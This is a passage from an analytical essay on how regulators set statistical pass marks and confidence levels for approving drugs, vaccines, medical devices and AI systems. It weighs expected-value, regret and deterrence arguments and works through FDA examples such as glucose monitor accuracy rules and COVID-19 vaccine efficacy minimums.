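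Jeffrey's division of labour partly works for product approval. A laboratory can report the number of failures and leave the confidence level to the regulator, who can approve a product for one use and refuse it for another. But the regulator still has to accept or refuse, and so has to make the value judgement that the laboratory left open. The laboratory also still makes some value judgements. If one answer in the 1,000-case test is borderline, the grader decides whether the system has 4 failures or 5, and therefore whether it passes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that scientists who advise policy makers cannot avoid such judgements, for practical reasons that include the difference between private and public decisions.

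Rudner recommended making the value judgements explicit and precise. For a regulator, that means estimating the two losses.

### Error rates that would minimise harm from disease

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to estimate these losses for drug trials. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. They calculated that total expected harm to patients would be lowest if this chance were 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The disease-by-disease figures below come from an earlier working paper version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

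Their model compares two possibilities. Either the drug does nothing except cause side effects, or it improves patients' average response by one-eighth of a standard deviation. Each is equally likely at the start. The cost of approving an ineffective drug is 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment in US data for 2010. The cost of rejecting an effective one is the severity of the disease, which Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate as

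severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease).

Severity is near 0 for a mild illness and would be 1 for a disease that kills everyone who has it. The model also includes two costs of the trial itself. Some participants receive an ineffective drug, and each additional participant slightly delays an effective drug for everybody else.

The regulator approves the drug if its result, measured in standard errors, exceeds a cut-off. Let *D* be the average result of an effective drug in those units and *r* the ratio of the severity of the disease to 0.07. For a trial of a given size, the cut-off with the lowest expected harm is

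cut-off = D/2 − ln(r)/D.

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, ln(r) is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the average results for an ineffective and an effective drug. A more severe disease lowers the cut-off. Montazerhodjat and Lo also choose the trial size to minimise expected harm. The last column of the table, derived from their cut-offs and trial sizes, gives the highest probability of being ineffective that a drug can have and still deserve approval.

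| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Optimal error rate | Approve if the probability of being ineffective is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 80% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 73% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 60% |
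| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 43% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 41% |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and too lenient for the other five. In the model, wrongful approval is the more harmful mistake only for those five, so the first premise of the fail-safe argument fails for the other 20.

The last two columns show again that an error rate can differ greatly from the probability that a drug is ineffective. For prostate cancer the optimal error rate is 1.2%, but a drug at the cut-off would still have a 41% chance of being ineffective. The error rate is low because the trial is large, so an ineffective drug rarely reaches the cut-off. The conventional standard is easy to misread in the same way. In this model, a trial with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power is optimal only if wrongful approval is about three times as harmful as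 wrongful refusal. Using the 2.5% as a probability in the loss formula would have given 39 times.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also explain that designers of clinical trials borrowed the usual error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where inspectors worry about rejecting a good batch of products. Trials therefore judge drugs by a standard developed for products like the belt buckles in Rudner's example.

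The exact figures for each disease are much less certain than the ranking. If the initial probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, so more than half of ineffective drugs would be approved. If the probability is 40%, the same formulas give an error rate of about 17.5%. With an error rate of 27.9% and a 50% initial probability, about 22% of the approved pancreatic cancer drugs would not work.

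Some of the model's omissions favour approval. It assigns the same harm from side effects to every drug, although some are far more toxic than average, and it leaves out what patients and insurers would pay for drugs that do nothing. It also assumes a fixed supply of drugs, although companies might submit weaker candidates if the standard were looser. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients could help FDA estimate the harm from each kind of mistake, while the agency would still make the final decision. FDA already shows some flexibility towards drugs for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in its published descriptions that its faster programmes use different statistical thresholds.

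### Choosing by expected value

A more radical proposal than varying the error rate by disease is to drop the requirement for statistical significance. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argues that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected benefit after costs. Keeping the old treatment until the evidence reaches 95% confidence means giving patients the option that is probably worse. On this view, uncertainty matters only for the separate decision of whether more research would be worth its cost.

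This is the strongest objection to the lower-bound rule because it weighs both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. The loss formula above is an expected-value calculation, so it does not support a fixed 95% confidence level for all products. The idea has also influenced practice. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reports that the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advised England's health service on treatments, funded a decision support unit. It also describes research commissioned from York on how the same methods could set priorities for medical studies in the United States.

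A hypothetical treatment illustrates how the two decisions are related. It has a 70% chance of adding 10,000 years of healthy life in each year of use and a 30% chance of taking away the same number. Its expected benefit is 7,000 − 3,000 = 4,000 healthy years per year, so Claxton's rule favours adoption. A regulator who required a probability of harm below 5% would refuse it. If a study could show for certain whether the treatment was beneficial or harmful, the health service would use it only if it was beneficial, and the expected benefit would rise to 7,000 healthy years per year. Economists call the difference of 3,000 a year the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any study could be worth.

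Now suppose that such a study takes one year and that its own cost is negligible.

| Decision | Expected benefit in year 1 | In each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve and never study it | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Refuse for a year while studying it | 0 | 7,000 | 63,000 |
| Approve, study it in use and withdraw it if harmful | 4,000 | 7,000 | 67,000 |

Waiting is much better than approval without further study. A regulator who compares only the immediate benefits of approval and refusal will miss this value of waiting. It is a good reason to refuse a treatment with a positive expected benefit if approval would end the research, for instance because patients will no longer join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. If the research can continue after approval, it is no reason to refuse, and the third row of the table is the best option. Waiting is also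 pointless if only use can produce the evidence, because the second row would then bring no benefit in any year.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for refusal. The table assumes that withdrawal stops all the damage. If one year's use of a harmful treatment also left lasting injuries, they would reduce the total in the third row, and waiting would become the better choice once the injuries took away more than about 13,300 healthy years. But a patient who dies for lack of a treatment has also suffered an irreversible loss, so a regulator has to count permanence on both sides. Lasting injuries also belong in L_approval from the start, and a regulator who has included them there shouldn't also demand a stricter confidence level because of them.

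Both replies keep the method of expected value and add a possible decision or a cost that a hasty calculation would have left out.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Claxton's approach needs a probability for every outcome, such as the 70% and 30% above. A regulator facing a new kind of product may have no good basis for assigning them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases. The decision-maker considers every set of probabilities that seems plausible, calculates each option's expected benefit under the set that is worst for that option, and chooses the option for which this figure is highest.

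This rule favours refusal when people know what life without the product is like but are unsure about the product. In the table of submitted systems, the regulator may know only that between 10% and 90% are unsafe. With a loss ratio of 19 to 1, a regulator that assumes the worst plausible share, 90%, approves only systems with at most one failure in 1,000. A regulator confident that the share was 10% would allow up to four failures.

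The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide which probabilities are plausible. If the regulator can't exclude the possibility that nearly all submitted systems are unsafe, even a very good result may not be enough for approval. Jeffrey had criticised an earlier and more extreme rule of this type, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, under which people act as if Nature were trying to harm them as much as possible. He objected that, since people fear different things, each would have to believe that the world was arranged against him in particular. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but he knew of no account of when it is.

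More data may not prevent wrongful refusal. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) examines problems in which even unlimited data would leave a treatment's effect uncertain, as when the patients in a trial differ from those who will later receive it. In the setting it studies, a decision-maker who maximises the worst-case expected benefit keeps the existing treatment regardless of the data. If a regulator reasoned this way, no test result could change the decision. The danger of wrongful refusal grows if analysts have already added caution at earlier steps, for example by choosing pessimistic inputs.

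### Regret instead of fixed error rates

Another way to decide without probabilities is to minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the outcome of a decision and the best outcome that was available. Refusing a cure causes regret, just as approving a harmful treatment does, so this criterion does not automatically favour the existing treatment.

In *Treatment Choice With Trial Data* (2019), the economist Charles Manski argues that hypothesis testing has little connection with the problem of choosing a treatment, and that researchers should use Wald's broader theory of statistical decisions instead. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that the expected regret of a test is the probability of an error multiplied by the size of the resulting loss. Conventional tests limit the probability of an error without considering the size of the loss.

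*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) retells an example of Manski's that shows what can go wrong. Patients on the existing treatment live for one year on average. With a new treatment they would live either four months or five years. The trial's designers follow the usual practice of allowing a 5% chance of wrongly approving the new treatment and a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

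| Error rates in the trial | Expected loss if the new treatment is worse | Expected loss if the new treatment is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% wrongful approval, 20% wrongful refusal | 0.05 × 8 months = 0.4 months | 0.20 × 4 years = 9.6 months |
| 20% wrongful approval, 5% wrongful refusal | 0.20 × 8 months = 1.6 months | 0.05 × 4 years = 2.4 months |

The conventional design accepts a large chance of losing four years to keep the chance of losing eight months low. Reversing the two error rates cuts the largest expected loss from 9.6 months to 2.4. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeat the criticism that the theory gives no reason for the usual error rates of 5% and 10–20%. They add that the theory considers only two treatments at a time, whereas doctors often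 choose among several.

The same method can set the pass mark in the 1,000-case test. Suppose again that unsafe systems fail in just over 1% of cases and that all safe ones have the same lower failure rate. The cut-off with the smallest maximum regret depends on that lower rate and on the loss ratio:

| Failure rate of safe systems | Most failures allowed if both mistakes are equally bad | Most failures allowed if wrongful approval is 19 times worse |
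|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 7 | 4 |

The 95% lower-bound rule allows 4 failures. If safe systems fail in 0.5% of cases, that is the right number for a regulator who considers wrongful approval much worse than wrongful refusal. If they fail in only 0.2%, it is the right number for a regulator who considers both mistakes equally bad. The regulator therefore needs a rough estimate of how often safe systems fail, as well as a judgment of how bad each mistake would be, before choosing a confidence level.

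Regret can also determine the size of a trial. Manski and Tetenov (2016), in *Sufficient trial size to inform clinical practice*, propose enrolling enough patients to make the resulting treatment choices nearly as good as they would be with full knowledge, instead of aiming for a conventional level of power. The trial then needs to be larger when a wrong choice would leave patients much worse off than when the treatments are so similar that the choice hardly matters.

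## The applicant's incentives and the burden of proof

An applicant chooses whether to apply, pays for the test and usually knows more about the product than the regulator does. The regulator's starting assumption about safety therefore affects how carefully applicants test and which products they submit. Comparing the harm of wrongful approval with that of wrongful refusal leaves out this effect because it treats the products submitted as fixed. The effect gives a second argument for the lower-bound rule, which would hold even if wrongful approval were no worse than wrongful refusal.

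### Who gains from a weak test

Suppose the limit is again a 1% failure rate, and the applicant decides how many cases to run. One developer has an unsafe system that fails in 2% of cases, and another has a safe one that fails in 0.2%.

| Cases tested | Start from "safe": unsafe system passes | Start from "not safe enough": unsafe system passes | Start from "not safe enough": safe system passes |
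|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| 299 | 61% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 15% | under 0.01% | 95% |

If the regulator presumes safety, the developer of the unsafe system does best to run only 20 cases, which are almost always enough for approval. The developer of the safe system has no reason to run more, since it would pass anyway. Under the lower-bound rule, 20 cases help neither developer. The developer of the safe system can raise its chance of approval from 55% to 95% by testing more, while the developer of the unsafe system gains nothing from a longer test.

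This incentive does more to make tests larger than to make them more relevant. Prescrire's *New drugs* (2019), an editorial in a French drug bulletin, argues that companies are unlikely to choose costlier, more informative trials that might turn out badly for their drug. How informative a trial is depends partly on which treatment the company compares the drug with and which outcomes it measures. A regulator who wants a demanding comparison therefore has to require it.

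### When a bad product is not worth testing

The economist Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models approval as a game. The regulator first commits to a pass mark. The applicant, who knows whether the product is good, then decides whether to pay for a test. If the product passes, the applicant earns the profit from approval, and if it fails, the applicant loses the cost of the test. An applicant who cares only about expected profit will stay away with a bad product if

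chance of passing by luck < cost of the test / profit from approval.

If a trial costs $50 million and approval would bring a $1 billion profit, the ratio of cost to profit is 5%. At that error rate the applicant would break even on average, because a 5% chance of $1 billion is worth $50 million. At 2.5% it would lose an average of $25 million, and at 10% it would gain an average of $50 million.

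If the regulator sets the error rate below the ratio, nobody in the model submits a bad product, so the regulator never approves one. Developers of good products still apply because their products are more likely to pass. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov's (2017) lecture slides on the paper, describes the test as a deterrent rather than a way to infer whether the product works.

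The deterrence argument is a reply to Manski's complaint that hypothesis testing has little to do with choosing a treatment. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, an earlier version of the paper, Tetenov (2014) calculates that a regulator who minimises the largest possible regret would use a 5% error rate only if it counted losses from wrongful approval 102 times as heavily as losses from wrongful refusal. For a 1% error rate, the factor would be 970. The deterrence argument uses only the cost of the test and the profit, so it needs no such factor.

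The case for a fully deterrent test depends on a pessimistic view of who might apply. Tetenov defends this view on the grounds that good ideas are scarce, while anyone can produce thousands of bad ones. A regulator with a firm estimate of the share of bad ideas would choose a somewhat looser test, accepting a few slightly harmful products in order to approve more good ones. As the estimated share approaches 100%, the best test approaches the fully deterrent one. The share is hard to estimate because existing tests already deter many bad proposals, which nobody can count.

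For an average drug in Phase III, the last stage of trials before approval, Tetenov puts the ratio at $119.2 million to $802 million, or 14.9%. He lacked profit figures for individual drugs, so he used average research spending per approved drug, which other economists had found to be close to average profit. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the ratio to 2.7%. The usual 2.5% error rate is about right for deterring bluffs with best-selling drugs but much stricter than necessary for average ones. Deterrence, like the comparison of losses, doesn't support using one confidence level for every product.

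### Cheap tests and large profits

A fixed error rate stops deterring bad applicants when profits grow or tests become cheaper. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a trial that costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% would make testing an ineffective drug unprofitable again.

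Software tests can be cheaper still. If the 1,000-case test costs $100 a case and approval is worth $10 million, testing costs 1% of the value of approval. A system with a failure rate just over the limit passes 2.9% of the time under the 95% rule, so its developer gains about $187,000 on average by testing it. To make that unprofitable, the regulator would have to allow at most 2 failures instead of 4. Much worse systems need no extra deterrent. One that fails in 1.5% of cases passes less than 0.1% of the time, so testing it would lose money even with 4 failures allowed.

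Bates and colleagues also simplify the FDA's practice into three rules and assume total trial costs of $50 million. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| Evidence required | Chance that a useless drug passes | A bluff pays if profit exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | $80 billion |
| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | $1 billion |

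The third rule is looser than FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Bates and colleagues worry that the much higher error rates proposed by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat would attract unpromising drugs. At the error rate of roughly 28% suggested for pancreatic cancer, a company would profit on average from a $50 million trial of a useless drug if approval were worth more than about $180 million. Companies' response to a looser standard could therefore cancel some of its benefit to patients.

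Such calculations may overstate the danger. A reviewer in The Cancer Letter, an oncology publication, argues that they leave out the cost of earlier trials. In one example, a company starts with 400 ineffective drugs and spends $1.8 billion on 360 that fail in Phase II. It spends another $880 million on Phase III trials of the remaining 40, and one reaches the market. To make money, the company would need a profit of more than $2.5 billion on that drug. The reviewer adds that regulators see much more than a single p-value. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their own figures omit lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. All of these factors discourage bluffing, so a regulator that can rely on them can deter it with a less strict test.

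A more basic difficulty is that companies seldom know whether their drug works. Tetenov shows that the deterrent still works for uncertain applicants under certain conditions, but it can fail when success would be extremely profitable. In his counterexample, the applicant believes that a product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be a success worth 20 times the cost of the test. The applicant has reason to run the test, although the regulator expects the product to do more harm than good. The prospect of a loss also cannot deter a developer who wrongly believes that its system is safe, so the regulator has only the test itself to protect against honest mistakes.

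### Staking money on the evidence

To set an error rate that deters applicants with inadequate products, the regulator has to know how much they would earn if approved. Bates and colleagues propose a contract that doesn't require the regulator to know this. The applicant pays for the test and chooses beforehand a formula that caps its profit according to the result. The regulator accepts any formula under which an inadequate product would earn, on average, no more than the test costs.

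Dividing the cap by the cost gives an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the product is not good enough. It works like the payout on a bet at fair odds or worse.

Suppose the developer in the 1,000-case test stakes $100,000 and claims a failure rate of 0.2%, where the limit is 1%. One suitable formula multiplies the stake by 0.998/0.99 for every correct case and by 0.002/0.01 for every failure. Each factor is the probability of that outcome at the claimed rate divided by its probability at the limit.

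| Failures in 1,000 | Cap on profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | $313 million |
| 1 | $62 million |
| 2 | $12 million |
| 3 | $2.4 million |
| 4 | $485,000 |
| 5 | $96,000 |

The cap for a system at the 1% limit would average exactly $100,000, so its developer could not expect to profit. A system as good as claimed would typically have about two failures.

The developer could also choose an all-or-nothing formula. A test that a bad product passes 5% of the time may pay 20 times the stake, or $2 million, while one that it passes 1% of the time may pay 100 times, or $10 million. A developer who expects to earn $10 million will choose the stricter test without being told to. Bates and colleagues prove that an all-or-nothing bet maximises the applicant's expected profit. They also prove that, if the regulator knows nothing about the mix of applicants, only contracts that make bad products unprofitable give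 the best worst-case result.

The main obstacle is that the regulator would have to verify the cost of the test and enforce the cap, and FDA does not regulate drug companies' profits. A risk-averse developer might also decide not to apply, even with a good product. Subsidising tests would help small developers, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) models a regulator that does this. But a subsidy weakens the deterrent. If the regulator paid half the cost of a $50 million trial, the highest error rate that deters a bluff for $1 billion would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

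### Repeated attempts

A 95% confidence level limits the chance of wrongful approval in one test. If a developer submits ten bad products, or the same one ten times, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With 20 attempts it is 64%.

Retesting a bad product until it passes is not profitable if every trial costs the full amount. At a 5% error rate, a bad product needs 20 attempts on average to pass, and at $50 million each, these cost the full $1 billion that approval would bring, as Tetenov's slides imply. But if each trial after the first costs only $1 million, ten attempts cost at most $59 million and give a 40% chance of earning $1 billion. Reanalysing old data until something passes, known as p-hacking, costs even less. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that a well-chosen threshold discourages p-hacking only to the extent that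 collecting data is expensive.

One remedy is to require a higher confidence level for each attempt. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts, so ten attempts at 0.5% each have a combined error rate of just under 5%. This also leads to more wrongful refusals. In the 1,000-case test, the correction lowers the number of permitted failures from 4 to 2, so a system that fails in 0.2% of cases passes 68% of the time instead of 95%. Its developer would need nearly 1,600 cases to restore the 95% pass rate.

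Whether the correction is worth its drawbacks depends on how much each attempt costs. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that a regulator should apply it in full when research costs are fixed and not at all when they rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses. Suppose that a company can use one $50 million trial to test ten useless treatments, each worth $1 billion if approved. At a 5% error rate it can expect $500 million in revenue, so the regulator has to cut the rate for each treatment to 0.5%. If the company must run ten separate trials, they cost $500 million and the original 5% is enough. This reasoning covers only deterrence, because if ten honest developers each test one bad product at the 5% rate, there is still a 40% chance that the regulator approves at least one.

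The regulator can correct for repeated attempts only if it knows how many there were. It helps if the applicant registers the cases, the grading method and the pass mark before testing begins, and the regulator ignores results from unregistered tests. The drawback is that testers may have to start again if they discover halfway through that the graders have misread the instructions.

Requiring developers to report every attempt would also reveal the failures that a single lucky pass leaves out. A system that fails in just over 1% of cases might pass one test with only 4 failures in 1,000 cases, but ten tests of that size would together show about 100 failures in 10,000 cases. The requirement is hard to enforce for tests that developers run privately, and it might discourage the informal testing they use to find faults.

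Banning further attempts would be too harsh, since a system that fails in 0.5% of cases misses the pass mark more than half the time. The contracts of Bates and colleagues let an applicant keep testing in stages, staking its current cap on each new stage. A bad result stays on the record and shrinks the cap, and a developer with a bad product cannot expect to profit, no matter when it stops testing.

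### Who has to prove what in an AI audit

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) applies the two starting assumptions to audits of AI systems and compares them with legal presumptions. If an auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules, the auditor bears the burden of proof, and the company has no incentive to supply evidence that could count against it. If the auditor presumes that the system does not comply, the burden falls on the company, which gains from supplying enough evidence to overturn the presumption.

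Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. They say the law asks for statistically significant audits without specifying the starting assumption or the period the data must cover. If a tool is presumed compliant, an employer does best to release as little data as possible. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women. With 20 applicants of each sex, an auditor could not distinguish this gap from chance, but with 400 of each the evidence would be overwhelming.

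The requirement can also be impossible to meet. An auditor who presumes compliance cannot produce a statistically significant finding that a fair tool is fair, since failing to find bias does not prove fairness. Cen and Alur suggest shifting the burden to the company when it would be too heavy for the auditor, though they presume compliance in the rest of their analysis.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can attract every compliant provider and deter all others. In their model, providers pay an entry fee and receive a licence that limits their profit based on the test results. The permitted error rate is the fee divided by the largest possible profit, the same ratio as Tetenov's. Singh et al. assume that providers know how their own systems behave and enter only if they expect to gain.

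They prove that perfect sorting is possible if and only if the set of forbidden result patterns is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own boundary, and convexity means that a random mixture of forbidden systems is also forbidden. A limit on the average failure rate meets this condition, because a system that switches at random between two systems that each fail too often also fails too often.

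With a checklist, the regulator usually has to let in some forbidden systems or keep out some compliant ones. Suppose a system must fail in less than 1% of cases on each of two tasks. System A never fails on the first task but fails in 1.6% of cases on the second, and system B does the reverse. Neither complies, but a service that picks one of them at random for each case fails in 0.8% of cases on both tasks, which complies. The expected value of any licence for this mixture is the average of its values for A and B. If neither A nor B can recover the entry fee, the mixture can't either, and neither can an honest provider with the same pattern of results.

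Checklists can still be useful. If each task has many independent cases, a regulator can require a separate confidence bound for each task, as some device rules do for sensitivity and specificity. This would still deter A and B, and the compliant providers most likely to stay away would be those close to the limits.

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on bird photo classifiers. A classifier that often relied on the background of the picture could not recover its entry fee of 15, while one trained to avoid this reached the profit cap of 250. The regulator had built its set of forbidden patterns from the first classifier, so it already knew what kind of failure to look for.

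## Thresholds for drugs, vaccines and medical devices

The FDA has written the lower-bound rule into law for one type of device, and uses versions of it for vaccines, drugs and diagnostic software. In each case, the agency had to decide where to set the threshold, what to measure, and how much uncertainty patients should accept.

### A rule for glucose monitors

An integrated continuous glucose monitor measures a diabetic person's blood sugar every few minutes through a sensor on or under the skin. It sends the readings to a phone or a pump that doses insulin automatically. A falsely high reading can lead the wearer or the pump to give too much insulin, which may cause dangerously low blood sugar.

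FDA set accuracy requirements for integrated continuous glucose monitors in 2018, when it authorised the Dexcom G6. *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) codified them as section 862.1355 of FDA's regulations. Applicants compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value must exceed 85%. Six similar requirements cover other ranges and larger errors.

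| Monitor's reading | Permitted error | Lower bound must exceed | Eversense 365: estimate | Eversense 365: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 15% | 70% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 15% | 80% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 40% | 99% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
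| Whole range | 20% | 87% | 92.0% | 91.8% |

The last two columns come from FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Eversense 365, whose sensor stays under the skin for up to a year. FDA cleared the device under a neighbouring section, 862.1357, so the comparison with these thresholds is only illustrative.

The rule allows small errors fairly often and large ones very rarely. Its limits on small errors are strictest at low readings, where the wearer may need to act quickly. A monitor must pass all seven tests, so one whose true accuracy falls below any threshold has at most a 5% chance of approval, even without a Bonferroni correction. This puts the burden on the applicant, because a monitor with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all seven only 48% of the time if the results were independent.

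Other parts of the regulation use no confidence bound. When the monitor shows less than 70 mg/dL, no laboratory value may be above 180, and when it shows more than 180, none may be below 70. Meeting this requirement in a study doesn't guarantee that such errors never happen. By the rule of three, 3,000 low readings with no such error show only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The regulation also allows at most 1% of readings to show glucose rising when it is falling fast, or falling when it is rising fast, but only the estimated share has to meet this limit.

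The Eversense results also show how much the lower bound depends on assuming that readings are independent. The 3,040 low readings came from only 110 people, yet the published lower bound of 86.3% almost exactly matches a calculation that treats every reading as independent. If each person contributed the same number of readings and errors within a person had a correlation of 0.2, the readings would be equivalent to only about a sixth as many independent ones, and the lower bound would drop to about 84.7%, just under the 85% threshold. The bound for 40% errors in the middle range would also fall slightly short, at about 98.9%. The regulation specifies the confidence level but not how to allow for repeated measurements on the same person.

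### Two minimums for COVID-19 vaccines

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease compared with a placebo. In June 2020, before any large COVID-19 vaccine trial had reported, FDA said a vaccine's estimated efficacy should be at least 50%, with the lower end of its confidence interval above 30%. FDA's *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020) reprints this guidance. The same criterion applied to interim analyses, with the confidence level adjusted for looking at the data more than once.

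Which minimum matters more depends on how many people in the trial fall ill. Suppose the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size and the analyst uses an exact two-sided 95% interval.

| Total COVID-19 cases in the trial | Most vaccine-group cases with the lower end above 30% | Most vaccine-group cases with the estimate at least 50% | Lowest estimated efficacy that passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
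| 50 | 13 | 16 | 65% |
| 100 | 31 | 33 | 55% |
| 150 | 49 | 50 | 51% |
| 200 | 68 | 66 | 51% |
| 300 | 106 | 100 | 50% |

The 30% minimum for the lower bound protects against lucky results. It is the stricter requirement in a small trial, where a vaccine with an estimated efficacy of 50% could easily be much less effective. Above roughly 160 cases, the stricter requirement is the 50% minimum for the estimate, which is there to make sure the vaccine is useful. Without it, a vaccine that was really 40% effective would pass in a large enough trial, because its lower bound would rise above 30%.

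In *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*, Fink (2020), a deputy director in FDA's vaccine office, gave the agency's reasons for refusing a weak vaccine even in a pandemic. Vaccinated people might feel safe and stop taking precautions. A weak vaccine could also make it harder to test better ones, and could become the standard of comparison for later vaccines that were weaker still. Fink added that the risk of deploying a weak vaccine grows with the number of candidates in late trials. If the agency had required only that the lower confidence bound on efficacy be above zero, and companies had tested ten useless vaccines, the chance that at least one passed would have been about 22%. With a minimum of 30% for that bound, a useless vaccine in a trial with 150 cases would pass less than 0.01% of the time.

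FDA gave less explanation for choosing 50%. Peter Marks, who led the agency's biologics centre, conceded that no calculation supported the figure, as Mezher (2020) reported in *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*. He explained that a much lower figure would admit vaccines with very little efficacy, while a minimum of 70% or 80% might have left the country without a vaccine until infection had made most people immune. Marks was informally weighing the risk of approving an inadequate vaccine against the risk of refusing a useful one.

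Fink set the same two minimums for emergency authorisation, although the law requires only that an emergency product "may be effective" and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The agency required this because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccine. An emergency can therefore justify either a strict or a loose threshold, depending on how many people a mistake would affect and how ill they already are.

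The first vaccines easily met the minimums. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 8 vaccinated people and 162 in the placebo group fell ill, which gives an estimated efficacy of 95% and a lower bound of about 90%. The minimums became contentious only when companies sought authorisation for young children after the virus had changed. The trade publication Pink Sheet had called the 50% figure an apparent precedent. In later coverage, linked from its article *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*, it expected Moderna's application for children under six to test the threshold, because estimated efficacy was around 50% or lower. Marks said the standard had not changed but accepted that a vaccine might do slightly worse in some groups. FDA authorised the vaccine for these children in June 2022, mainly because their antibody levels were similar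 to those of young adults.

FDA had planned from the start to revise the guidance in light of public comments and experience. Its *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2023) dropped the required numbers for the estimate and the lower bound, and asked applicants to ensure that both were "appropriately justified". This lets the threshold reflect changed circumstances. By then most people had some immunity from infection or earlier doses, so a trial would measure only the extra protection from another vaccine. But applicants no longer know the threshold in advance, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency has treated two applicants equally.

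Changing the type of evidence required can matter as much as changing the threshold. The FDA had previously accepted immune responses as evidence for updated COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2025 it announced that it would require placebo-controlled trials before approving new or updated COVID-19 vaccines for people not at higher risk, according to KFF's *How Could FDA's New Guidance Affect COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage in the U.S.?* (2025).

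### Non-inferiority trials

Once an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. An applicant can instead compare the new treatment with the existing one and try to show the new one is not much worse. The non-inferiority margin is the largest amount by which the new treatment may be worse.

Take an invented antibiotic for a mild infection from which 60% of patients recover without treatment. Earlier trials found that 80% recover with the drug, a benefit of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 26. A company wants to replace it with a drug that has fewer side effects. The margin follows in two steps:

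- Take the pessimistic end of the old drug's benefit, 14 points, because its true benefit may be smaller than the estimate.
- Decide how much of this benefit the new drug must preserve. If the answer is half, the margin is 7 points.

FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials sets one margin, M1, statistically and then a second, M2, by medical judgement. A drug with important advantages might deserve a larger M2, but M2 can never exceed M1, because a drug no better than a placebo could then qualify.

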